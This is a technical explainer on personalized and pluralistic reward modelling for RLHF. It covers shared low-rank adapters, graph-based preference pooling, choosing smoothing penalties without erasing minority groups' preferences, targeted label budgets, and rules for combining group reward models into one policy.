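Mixing a few scores leaves the rest of the language model the same for everyone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply, changes the model's internal weight matrices by adding the product of two thin matrices to each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, share one of the two and make the other personal:

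$$\Theta_i = \Theta_0 + B\,W_i.$$

Here $\Theta_0$ is the original matrix, $B$ is shared by everyone and $W_i$ belongs to person $i$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 32, $B$ has 131,072 parameters, and so does each $W_i$. Five people need 786,432 parameters in total, compared with 1,310,720 if each person has their own $B$. Adding a person would leave $B$ unchanged but require fitting a new $W_i$, which has far more parameters than a few mixing weights.

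With $m$ people and $n$ comparisons each, Liu and colleagues show that the policy for person $i$ falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k(d_1+m d_2)}{m n\,\nu}+\frac{k d_2}{n}+\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{T}{m}}+b_i}.$$

The matrix is $d_1$ by $d_2$, $k$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\nu$ is larger when people's differences lie mainly along $k$ common directions. The first term covers the shared part, and the second covers what must be learned from the person's own comparisons. The last two terms measure what the shared directions leave out, across everyone ($T$) and for this person ($b_i$). More comparisons from the same people do not reduce either term.

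The experiment used the five busiest annotators in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries, with 5,373 comparisons each. Liu and colleagues predicted 74.65% of held-out choices with Llama-3-8B, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the smaller GPT-J, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. With about 6,200 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of more than half a percentage point, so the GPT-J gain could be chance. For each model, the best version first trained one adapter on everyone's data and then personalized it. These annotators had plenty of data, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who give ten answers.

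### Passing information between people

Two people may have the same tastes without having judged any of the same responses. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one person judges response pairs A and B, a second judges B and C, and a third judges C and D. The first and third people have no pair in common, but the second connects them by sharing a pair with each.

CoPL (Collaborative Preference Learning) builds a graph that links people to the responses they judged, with one kind of link for chosen responses and another for rejected ones.

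1. Each person and response starts with a random list of 512 numbers.
2. In each of four rounds, every list is updated from the lists it is linked to, using different learned weights for the two kinds of link.
3. The inner product of a person's list and a response's list is the predicted score. Training adjusts the starting lists and the weights to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. The person's final list then selects one of eight small LoRA adapters in a language model. The chosen adapter works alongside one that everyone shares, so the reward model can score text that is not in the graph.

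These links record who judged what, whereas the links in a similarity graph are a developer's assumptions about who is alike.

CoPL needs no extra training to add a new person. It finds existing people who liked the same responses and averages their lists, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences better fit the new person's answers. Suppose the new person has given two answers, and the models for three existing people assign that pair of answers probabilities of 0.56, 0.49 and 0.07. Weights proportional to these probabilities would be 50%, 44% and 6%. The setting used in the experiments favors the best fit more strongly, giving weights of about 87%, 13% and almost zero.

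Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who cared about different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows accuracy for new people with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open language model. The last column gives the accuracy from training a separate model for each true group on all of that group's data.

| New people | One pooled model | PAL | CoPL | True groups known |
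|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 8 answers each | 62.8% | 59.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Four groups, 16 answers each | 55.7% | 57.1% | 61.6% | 61.3% |

With two groups, total accuracy largely obscures how poorly the pooled model does on pairs where the groups disagree. For people in the training data, it was right on 49.9% of those pairs, compared with 74.5% of the pairs where the groups agreed. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't beat 50% on disputed pairs when the groups are equal in size. With four groups, most of CoPL's advantage comes from the graph. When Choi and colleagues replaced the lists from the graph with ones learned separately for each person, accuracy for people in the training data fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, close to the pooled model's 56.2%.

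If the groups were split 1 to 9 instead, the graph could make a minority member's list look like those of the majority. On pairs where both groups agree, about nine in ten of the people connected to a minority member would belong to the majority, and information passes along those connections. Answers on pairs where the groups disagree would counteract this, but someone who gives eight answers may have judged few such pairs.

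### Starting from a global model

A developer can also start with a global reward model trained on broad data and fine-tune a copy for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using PRISM. The method drops comparisons on which the global model already agrees with the annotator, since these add little information about the country. It also gives less weight to strong disagreements. If the global model scores the response the annotator rejected $\Delta$ points higher than the chosen one, the comparison gets a weight of $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a setting close to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.82 and a lead of 2 gives 0.14.

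These are average accuracies across the seven countries with a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Training on the country's data | All held-out choices | Choices that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Dropping agreements only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Reducing strong disagreements only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
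| Both, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The full method gains 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but it still predicts the wrong choice 71% of the time when annotators in a country contradict the global model. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, the full method scores 61.8%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% for reducing strong disagreements alone.

Oh and colleagues don't treat high accuracy in the last column as a goal, because a model could reach it by learning extreme or careless choices. Some of those choices are surely noise, but a country with a strong and lasting preference of its own would also produce strong disagreements with the global model, and the method gives these the least weight. Asking the same people again would help distinguish noise from lasting preferences.

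Oh and colleagues also compared the models' scores with people's answers to opinion surveys in four of the countries. Average similarity was 83.0% for the global model and 89.7% for the method. However, they had picked countries where the method did well on PRISM, and similarity fell slightly in Australia.

### Shared components or a smoothness penalty

Shared components can represent opposed groups without weakening either group's preferences. If group A's parameters are $v$ and group B's are $-v$, a single component with weights of 1 and −1 fits both exactly. A squared-error smoothness penalty, with equal data for each group, one link of weight 1 between them and $\lambda = 1$, would shrink the estimates to $v/3$ and $-v/3$.

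A model with shared components cannot represent a preference that none of its components captures. Suppose 99 groups differ only in whether they like long or short answers, with parameters of 0.2 or −0.2 for length. The hundredth group cares only about religious content, with a parameter of 0.6. With equal data and a single component, the best squared-error fit uses that component for length, because the squared parameters sum to 3.96 for length and only 0.36 for religion. The hundredth group then appears to have no preferences. Under a smoothness penalty with $\lambda = 5$ and 400 comparisons per group, the hundredth group would keep a parameter of about 0.5 for religion if it were linked to two other groups with weight 1 each.

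Adding a second component would solve the problem here, but a developer may not know that one is missing. This risk is greatest when the components stay fixed while the population changes, as in Freedman's system. A smoothness penalty avoids this risk by letting every group use every feature. But it needs a graph linking the groups, and a wrong link can also hide what a small group wants.

| | Missing component | Wrong link or too strong a penalty |
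|---|---|---|
| What happens to the group's preference | It disappears or turns into a mixture of other preferences | It moves toward the linked groups' preferences |
| Effect of more data from the group, with components or $\lambda$ fixed | The error levels off at a high value | The error keeps falling |
| Where the errors occur | On prompts that involve the missing value | On prompts where the linked groups disagree |
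| Change that reduces the error | Adding a component or giving the group its own head | Weakening the link or lowering $\lambda$ |

If the language model's features don't register religious content in the first place, neither method can recover the preference.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by writing $\theta_g = Bw_g + u_g$, where $u_g$ is a correction for group $g$, and penalising the size of $u_g$. The estimate for a group with ten comparisons would then rely almost entirely on the shared components. For a group with thousands of comparisons, the correction could capture a value that the shared components miss. The developer could then look for large corrections to find groups that need another component.

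## Setting the penalty strength and finding what it erases

Every form of pooling has a setting that controls how far small groups' models move toward everyone else's, which for a smoothness penalty is λ. Developers usually judge λ by its average effect on all comparisons, but the groups that pooling could harm most supply few of those comparisons.

### Choosing λ from held-out choices

The standard method is cross-validation:

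1. Divide the annotators in each group into five sets, keeping each person's comparisons together.
2. Fit the group models to four of the sets, once for each value of λ on a coarse scale such as 0, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
3. Calculate the log loss on the fifth set.
4. Repeat with a different set left out each time, and choose the λ with the lowest average loss.

Splitting individual comparisons instead would put the same people in both the training and test data, so a model could do well by learning their personal habits.

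Tuck and colleagues also choose λ by the model's error on unseen data. *Portfolio Construction Using Stratified Models* (2021), which applies the same penalty to financial data, picks settings with the lowest or nearly lowest loss and favors more smoothing.

A λ that works well for one graph may work badly for another, because the fit depends only on λ multiplied by the link weights. Doubling every weight and halving λ leaves the fit unchanged. *Joint Graph Learning and Model Fitting in Laplacian Regularized Stratified Models* notes that people typically set the weights by rules of thumb, and that their scale is especially arbitrary. A developer who changes the weights should therefore choose λ again.

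### A minority that changes sides

Take a majority group A with 1,000 comparisons and a minority group B with 20. Separate fitting gives A a score gap of +1 in favour of a direct medical answer and B a gap of −1. With squared loss and one link of weight 1, the fit minimises

$$1000(\theta_A-1)^2 + 20(\theta_B+1)^2 + \lambda(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$\theta_A = 1-\frac{0.002\lambda}{1+0.051\lambda}, \qquad \theta_B = -1+\frac{0.1\lambda}{1+0.051\lambda}.$$

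The minority's estimate changes sign when λ passes about 20.4. The errors in this table treat the separate estimates as the truth.

| λ | Majority's estimate | Minority's estimate | Minority's squared error | Average over all comparisons | Average over the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.99 | −0.60 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 20.4 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
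| 60 | 0.97 | +0.48 | 2.2 | 0.04 | 1.09 |
| No limit | 0.96 | +0.96 | 3.8 | 0.08 | 1.92 |

At λ = 60 the model has the minority favouring an answer it opposes, yet the average error over all comparisons is only 0.04. (These values of λ are about ten times what they would be with log loss.)

The problem is just as hard to see in the average log loss on held-out choices. If the true gaps are +1 and −1, raising λ from 0 to 60 increases the minority's expected loss from 0.58 to 0.83, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing. But with the groups in the same proportions, the average over all comparisons rises only from 0.582 to 0.587. A developer who accepts any λ with close to the lowest average loss, and prefers larger values, could easily choose 60.

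With only these two groups and unlimited test data, the lowest average would still be at λ = 0. But a whole graph usually has a single λ. If the majority consisted of several linked groups that agreed with one another, a larger λ would make their estimates less noisy. Because the majority has 50 times as many comparisons, an improvement of 0.005 per comparison across it would cancel the minority's loss of 0.25.

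The remedy is to calculate the held-out loss within each group and then average across groups, weighting them equally or by population. The training loss can remain a sum over comparisons, so small groups still borrow more from other groups than large ones do.

A developer could instead choose the λ that minimises worst-group error, but that measure is very noisy. If a model predicts 70% of choices correctly in each of 30 groups, and each group has 20 held-out comparisons, the worst group will typically appear to have an accuracy of about 50%. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) compared tuning for worst-group error with tuning for overall error in simulations of numerical prediction. With 26,000 training points, tuning for worst-group error helped the worst group. With 260, it was unreliable, and it gave one method a higher worst-group error than tuning for the overall average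 did. The paper recommends tuning for the measure that matters when there is enough validation data, and otherwise, in many cases, using the overall loss.

Averaging over the few worst groups is a compromise. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) found in *Stylized Meta-Album* that tuning image classifiers this way gave better final worst-group accuracy when there were many groups.

### Choosing λ without held-out data

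Marginal likelihood uses all the data for fitting. It treats the penalty as a prior belief about how much linked groups differ, and the best λ is the one that makes the observed data most probable under that belief. This λ lies between the extremes, because a very weak penalty spreads probability thinly over almost any difference and a very strong one makes large differences nearly impossible.

For one pair of groups, let $D$ be the difference between the separate estimates, $V$ the variance of that difference due to sampling noise, and $s^2$ the variance of the true difference under the prior. Before seeing the data, the model expects $D$ to have a mean of zero and a variance of $s^2+V$. The most probable setting is

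$$s^2 = \max(0,\; D^2 - V).$$

In the example, $D$ is 2 and $V$ is about 0.26, so $s^2$ is 3.74. This corresponds to a λ of about 1.4 on the table's scale and leaves the minority's estimate at −0.87.

The result is very different if the developer estimates one λ from many links. Suppose there are 30 such pairs of groups, 29 of which truly agree and differ only by the usual noise. The average of $D^2$ is then about 0.38 and $s^2$ falls to 0.12. The best shared λ is about 40, which gives the one dissenting minority an estimate of +0.3. Marginal likelihood doesn't favour groups for having more comparisons here, but it still fits λ to the typical link. Using separate values of λ for different kinds of link, such as those between age bands and those between countries, reduces this problem if there are enough links of each kind.

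### Limiting how far an estimate can move

The conflict between total and individual error is a classical result. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, for three or more quantities measured with equal normal noise, shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris explain that shrinkage can raise the expected error for one of $k$ quantities to as much as roughly $k/4$ times that of its separate estimate, and that the maximum for their 18 baseball players was 4.6 times.

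Their remedy, limited translation, shrinks as usual but caps how far each estimate can move. If $\hat\theta_g$ is the separate estimate, $\tilde\theta_g$ the pooled one and $e_g$ the standard error of the separate estimate, the capped estimate is

$$\hat\theta_g + \max\big(-c\,e_g,\; \min(c\,e_g,\; \tilde\theta_g-\hat\theta_g)\big),$$

where $c$ sets the cap. For the players, a cap of 0.68 standard errors cut the maximum from 4.6 to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the expected savings from shrinkage.

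The cap raised the prediction for Roberto Clemente, the exceptional hitter, from 0.290 to 0.351, close to his eventual 0.346. But it made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and then hit 0.316, lowering it from 0.244 under ordinary shrinkage to 0.218. Across all 18 players, total squared error was 17.6 without shrinkage, 5.0 with ordinary shrinkage and 5.8 with the cap. A slightly looser cap had the lowest error, 4.5.

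In *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, Koenker and Gu (2026) treat this kind of rule as protection against a wrong prior and warn that methods with low total error can still "fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals".

In the 1,000-to-20 example, the minority's standard error is about 0.50. With the cap from the baseball example, its estimate could move by at most 0.34, to −0.66, however large λ was. Under a cap of $c$ standard errors, pooling can change the sign of a group's estimate only if the group's own estimate is within $c$ standard errors of zero. Groups with less data have larger standard errors, so their estimates can still move further toward those of other groups.

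A reward model has thousands of parameters, so the developer can apply the cap to predicted score gaps. The developer starts with the group's separate head and blends in more of the smoothed head until the predictions on a set of common response pairs have moved as far as the cap allows. If the heads are linear and share a body, the blend is also linear, so it still ranks responses consistently.

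### When the minority's own estimate may be wrong

So far the example has treated −1 as the minority's true preference, but it is an estimate from 20 comparisons, in which the group chose the direct answer five or six times. An evenly split group would choose it six times or fewer in about 6% of samples. A defender of the larger λ could reasonably say that the penalty is correcting a sampling error.

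The 95% confidence interval for the minority's gap runs from about −2.0 to just below zero, so its opposition to the direct answer is only barely established. But the link assumes that the two groups are similar, and the test of that is an interval for their difference:

$$D \pm 1.96\sqrt{V_A+V_B} = 2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.005+0.254},$$

or about 1.0 to 3.0. If the minority really had the majority's gap of +1, it would choose the direct answer six times or fewer in under one sample in 10,000. The data therefore leave some doubt about whether the minority opposes the direct answer, but very little about whether it differs from the majority.

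At λ = 60, the two fitted gaps differ by only 0.49, well outside the interval. The fitted difference stays inside the interval only if λ is below about 19.5. If the minority had instead chosen the direct answer 12 times, the interval would run from −0.3 to 1.5. Pooling would then be reasonable, though the data would still allow a large difference.

The interval is too narrow if a few people gave most of the comparisons. If two people gave ten comparisons each and individuals' gaps had a variance of 1, it would widen to roughly 0.3 to 3.7. Asking the same people again would show whether their own preferences last but not whether other members share them, so it would not fix this. A developer who checks 30 links should also expect one or two intervals to exclude zero by chance.

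### Checks by group and by link

After choosing λ, the developer can look for erased preferences in five steps:

1. Compare each group's held-out loss under separate fitting, the chosen λ and complete pooling. Use the same comparisons for all three models, since this removes much of the noise.
2. Find the groups with the highest error and test them again on new data, because a group can look worst through bad luck.
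3. List the response pairs on which a group's separate and smoothed models favour different responses.
4. Calculate how much of the penalty each link carries.
5. Remove the suspicious links one at a time, refit the models and see which groups' predictions change or improve.

When rare, extreme preferences matter, Raj recommends a separate audit of minority raters for the first step, because shrinkage most changes the estimates for people with little data.

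For the third step, changes of direction matter most when the separate model's score gap is large compared with its standard error. A change from 0.05 to −0.05 means little. Changes of direction can also be counted between groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures how often two randomly drawn groups favour opposite chatbots. In data from Chatbot Arena, the rate was 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs of chatbots. The reversals typically occurred between English prompts and prompts in other languages.

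Link $gh$'s share of the penalty is $w_{gh}\lVert\theta_g-\theta_h\rVert^2$ divided by the sum of this quantity over all links. In the earlier chain of four age bands, where the two younger bands opposed the two older ones, the middle link's share is 82% at λ = 1, which correctly locates the boundary.

But a link that has already erased a disagreement carries almost no penalty, because the two estimates it joins are nearly equal. In the 1,000-to-20 example, the penalty rises to 19.6 when λ is about 20, then falls to 14.6 at λ = 60 and 1.5 at λ = 1,000. The developer should therefore also calculate the shares from the separate estimates, allowing for their noise.

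The most direct way to test a link between groups is to refit the model without it, which takes little compute when the groups share a frozen body and differ only in their heads. If removing the link improves a small group's predictions on held-out data, the link was probably wrong. If there are too few held-out data to tell, but removing the link reverses the group's predictions, the group's model depends on the developer's assumption that the groups are alike.

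### Conflicts that summaries hide

A developer who looks only at a system's overall results can miss large disagreements between groups. On MultiPref, Jha's crowd workers and experts ranked the six language models in exactly the same order. Yet on items where each pool agreed internally, the two pools gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting ties, though some of this could be chance. The same thing happened on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of such items.

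Jha shows that the identical rankings are weak evidence of agreement. Switching pools on MultiPref typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points. The two closest models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When he resampled the items, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. He estimates that this chance would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range of win rates, and nearly 100% with 20. The rankings matched partly because there were few models and most were far apart.

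He also found that three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority four to seven percentage points more often than with the experts'. If a developer uses an AI judge to check group models, the scores may favour whichever group the judge resembles.

Merging groups before looking for conflicts can also hide those conflicts. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2026) tracks them with a sheaf, a mathematical structure that attaches data to each part of a network, with rules for checking whether the data agree where parts overlap. Each source, which could be an annotator or a group, ranks the responses it has seen. The method links two sources if they have responses in common, and marks the link as a conflict if they rank those responses in different orders.

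Suppose three groups rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. All three links between the groups are conflicts. If the developer merges the first two groups and requires a ranking that satisfies both, A must come before B, B before C, and C before A, which is impossible. The merged group has no ranking to compare with the third group's, so the number of conflicting links falls from three to zero. The sheaf method instead records the conflict inside the merged group. A program finds it by drawing an arrow for each required order and looking for a loop.

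Looking for loops also finds conflicts that comparing groups two at a time would miss. If one group has only compared A with B, another B with C, and a third C with A, no two groups have ranked the same pair of responses, so no two can directly disagree. The three groups can still form a loop if the first prefers A to B, the second B to C, and the third C to A.

The method makes no allowance for noise, so swapping two almost equally good responses counts as a conflict, just as reversing the whole ranking does. In Sargsyan's simulation with 50 voters and eight alternatives, 174 of 179 links were in conflict, which does little to show a developer where to look. All his tests used invented rankings. For preference data, it would make sense to include only orderings that a group's comparisons clearly support. Unlike a penalty share, the result would not depend on the size of the score gaps.

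### When to collect more data

A penalty can only replace a group's own feedback to the extent that its neighbours want the same things. Suppose the neighbour's score gap is known exactly and the true difference between the groups is $D$. Even with the best possible λ, the small group's expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{\,n/5 + 1/D^2\,},$$

where $n$ is its number of comparisons and $5/n$ is roughly the variance of its separate estimate at a gap of ±1. Without the link, the error is $5/n$. The link is therefore worth at most $5/D^2$ extra comparisons from the group itself.

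If the groups differ by 0.2, a well-chosen penalty can replace about 125 comparisons from the minority, which saves a lot of work. If they differ by 1, it can replace only five. In the 1,000-to-20 example, where the difference is 2, collecting two more comparisons from the minority would help more than any penalty could. These numbers apply to a single score gap, and a reward model with many features needs more data. In practice the developer also doesn't know the difference between the groups, $D$, so a real penalty will do worse than these numbers suggest.

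Twenty extra comparisons would improve the minority's estimate far more than the majority's. They would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.13 if collected from the minority, but only from 0.0051 to 0.0050 if collected from the majority.

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to spend a limited budget for human feedback. A small language model first uses written profiles of many people to predict how each would judge pairs of responses. The developer can then replace some predictions with real labels. A person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them, so each real label removes the error from one comparison.

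Their method, WAPA, estimates these errors by comparing the small model's predictions with those of three other models. At each step it chooses the comparison with the largest value of approximately

$$\text{estimated error} \times w_i \times (U_i+0.5)^{\rho-1},$$

where $w_i$ is the priority given to person $i$ and $U_i$ is their current estimated utility. With $\rho=1$ and equal priorities, the method maximises average utility. A lower $\rho$ directs more labels to people whom the current labels represent badly. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the average can leave one group with very low utility even when the budget could meet every group's minimum needs.

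The method was tested on simulated people from four regions, with real labels for 20% of comparisons. The target group was a random tenth of these people. This table averages the utilities over the four regions.

| How the budget was spent | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real labels | 81.6% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Random comparisons | 85.3% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| Comparisons where the small model was least certain | 86.5% | 82.2% | 86.1% |
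| WAPA, equal priorities | 90.1% | 87.4% | 90.0% |
| WAPA, double priority for the target group and $\rho=-5$ | 90.0% | 87.1% | 93.9% |

Choosing comparisons by the model's uncertainty hardly helped the worst-served people, perhaps because a model can be wrong about them even when its uncertainty is low. Doubling the target group's priority while keeping $\rho=1$ raised the group's utility by nine to ten points, but used more than a third of the budget and left everyone else worse off. Lowering $\rho$ to −5 recovered some of that loss.

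Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the labels. With double priority for the target group and $\rho=-5$, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that real labels for every comparison would have brought, compared with 40% to 49% for choosing by uncertainty. But the priorities mattered much less after training. In the two regions where they tried four settings, no group's utility on new comparisons varied by more than 0.13 percentage points. A developer who gives a minority more of the labelling budget should therefore check that the trained system serves it better.

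These tests did not compare extra labels with a smoothness penalty. They also used synthetic people whose answers were already in the dataset. A developer would have to find and pay real members of a small group, whose answers would be noisier.

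## From group models to the behaviour of one system

Once the group models are fitted and checked, the developer still has to decide what the assistant will do when they conflict.

### Three aims on one prompt

In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims for a system whose users disagree. An Overton system presents the range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political positions the public finds acceptable.) A steerable system answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is asked to take. A distributional system gives each answer as often as people in a given population would give it.

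Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply the three aims to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. An Overton system would describe all three positions in one response. A steerable system told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility would argue from that priority. A distributional system would recommend the three positions in those proportions across its conversations, so a user who asked once might see only one view.

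A system can meet one aim and fail the others, so each needs its own test. For the Overton aim, Wu and Bodhwani measure coverage, the share of supported views that the response includes, and validity, the share of included views that people actually support. A response that described broad expansion, exemptions and a ban on all cars would score two thirds on both. For the distributional aim, they compare frequencies, but a single distance score can hide a missing view. A system that gave the three views 50%, 50% and 0% of the time would misplace only a fifth of its answers but never give the view that one person in five holds.

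Group models can serve all three aims. To find the range of views, the developer can collect the responses that each group's model scores highest. To steer the system toward one group, they can use that group's model. To match a population, they can pick a group at random in proportion to its size and give the response its model scores highest. Too strong a smoothness penalty would damage all three. A minority's position could disappear from the collected responses, steering toward that minority could return the majority's answer, and the majority's answer would appear too often in the responses meant to match the population.

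### Whose judgments count

The aims also depend on whose judgments the system should reflect. Wu and Bodhwani call this group the human reference. It can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as people over 65. For the car-free streets, the developer might choose the city's residents, everyone who travels there or the chatbot's users, and the majority view could easily differ between these groups.

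A model can match the preferences of a large population and still be wrong about the groups within it. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures matches the overall 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

The system's behaviour also depends on how the groups are weighted. If every group has equal weight, splitting one group into two doubles its influence relative to each of the others, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Weighting groups by population avoids this if every person belongs to exactly one group.

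Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both an aim and a real human reference. Some papers covered several combinations of the two, for a total of 38. Of these, 18 were distributional, 16 were steerable and only four were Overton. All four Overton cases used a whole population as the reference, so there is little evidence on whether a system that aims to show every reasonable view includes those held mainly within one country or minority.

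### Three rules for a single policy

The developer often wants one policy for everyone. Suppose the population has two groups, and each group's model gives these invented scores to three answers about the streets.

| Answer | Group 1 (60% of people) | Group 2 (40%) | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Expand with exemptions | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
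| Keep current access | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | 1 |

Three common rules lead to three different answers. Keeping current access has the highest average. Expanding with exemptions gives the worse-off group its best result. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, broad expansion beats expansion with exemptions by 54% to 46% and current access by 60% to 40%. These results do not include the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

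#### The highest average

Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel, and the arbitrary zero of each group's scores doesn't affect which answer has the highest average. The objection is that 60% of people get the answer they like least because the other 40% feel more strongly, and the only evidence of this strength is how consistently people chose. If careless clicking halved group 2's scores, broad expansion would have the highest average.

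An error in a small group's model has little effect on an average. Random errors across group models also partly cancel, but pooling errors don't, because they all shift scores in the same direction. If a smoothness penalty moved group 2's scores a quarter of the way toward group 1's, they would become 1.5 for broad expansion, 4 for exemptions and 7 for current access. The averages would then be 4.2, 4.0 and 3.4. The winner would change from the minority's favourite to the majority's, even though each group's ranking would stay the same.

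#### The worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, trains the policy to maximize the lowest group score. SharedRep-RLHF builds on the same rule. In the table, this rule selects a compromise that neither group likes best but both find acceptable.

The rule's weakness is that one small group can determine the policy. Suppose a third group, making up 1% of the population, scores exemptions at 0 and the other two answers at 3. The best policy for the worst-off group would then never suggest exemptions. It would choose at random between the two answers that divide everyone else.

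The rule also needs both groups' scores to have the same zero point, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 6 to all of group 2's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but broad expansion would then score 6 for both groups and the rule would choose it, even though group 2 likes it least. The developer could measure each group's gain over the starting policy, but choosing that baseline is a judgement about what the groups are entitled to, which the data can't determine.

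Noise is also a problem, as it is with worst-group error. The policy may favour a group that looks worst off only because of an unlucky sample.

A related method minimises the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that this can leave other groups far from the best they could have. Suppose one group chooses almost at random, so no model can get that group's average loss below 0.69. If better training could cut another group's loss from 0.60 to 0.30, the improvement would not change the quantity being minimised, because the largest loss would still be 0.69.

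#### Between the average and the minimum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a formula that covers both of these rules and everything between them. With $s_g$ for group $g$'s share of the population and $r_g$ for its score, the combined score of an answer is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_g s_g\,e^{\alpha r_g}.$$

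This becomes the average as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and it approaches the lowest group score as $\alpha$ becomes very negative. At $\alpha=-0.1$, the three answers in the table score 3.2, 4.0 and 3.5, so even a slight preference for equality is enough to select exemptions. Unless $\alpha$ is zero, the result again depends on where each group's scale has its zero.

Park and colleagues also guard against errors in the reward models. They collect all the reward models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. This makes the policy less likely to produce answers whose scores are high but uncertain.

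#### Pairwise majority

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, replaces scores with the share of people who prefer each answer to each other answer. It treats training as a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the response that people prefer, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself. If one answer wins a majority against every other answer, the policy that solves the game always gives that answer.

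When majorities form a cycle, the solution is a mixture of answers. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 30 percentage points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. Only one policy is unbeaten by any other, and it gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. These percentages depend on the sizes of the pairwise margins, so they differ from the 40%, 35% and 25% of people who rank A, B and C first.

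Nash learning doesn't require scores to have comparable sizes or a common zero. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect it, but Halpern and colleagues note in their survey of social choice that near-copies can.

The rule's main weakness is that it ignores how strongly people feel. Group 2 would get an answer it scores 9 points below its favourite. Errors in the group models matter only if they change which answer wins a contest, but then the policy changes completely. If group 1 made up 55% of the population instead of 60%, exemptions would beat both other answers, and the assistant would stop recommending broad expansion. Moving group 2's scores halfway toward group 1's would change neither this rule's choice nor the worst-off rule's.

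### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also avoid choosing a single winner. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), train a small set of weighted reward models and a separate policy for each. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first response equals the share of annotators who do. If 60% of annotators prefer the first, for instance, models with a combined weight of 0.6 should score it higher. The method needs several judgments of each pair, but it doesn't require the annotators' identities or groups.

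One reward model per annotator would be perfectly calibrated but impractical, and a much smaller set can come close. If the developer could draw $k$ annotators at random and weight their reward models equally, the expected squared error for any pair would be at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 models, that bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of at most ten percentage points.

Since the developer can't observe the annotators' reward models, they have to build the set from the shares. Halpern and colleagues do this in stages:

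1. Train one reward model on the share of annotators who prefer each response.
2. Find how far the current set's predictions are from those shares, and train another model to correct the errors.
3. Recalculate all the weights, and repeat until a new model no longer helps on held-out data.

The experiments used four datasets and sets of up to eight models based on Llama-3-8B. Two to four models were enough to beat the best result that any single deterministic reward could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six. But a deterministic reward is a weak baseline, because it predicts that everybody will choose the higher-scoring response. On a 60/40 pair, its squared error is at least 0.16, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% exactly with a score gap of about 0.4. The experiments therefore don't show that a set of models is better than ordinary reward modelling at predicting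 what share of annotators will prefer each response.

The trained models disagreed with one another on MultiPref, where the correlations between their rankings of new responses ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, but this doesn't mean they represent real groups. If every annotator chose A over B six times in ten, the method would still produce some models that always prefer A and others that always prefer B, because it treats noise as lasting disagreement unless the developer has separated the two beforehand.

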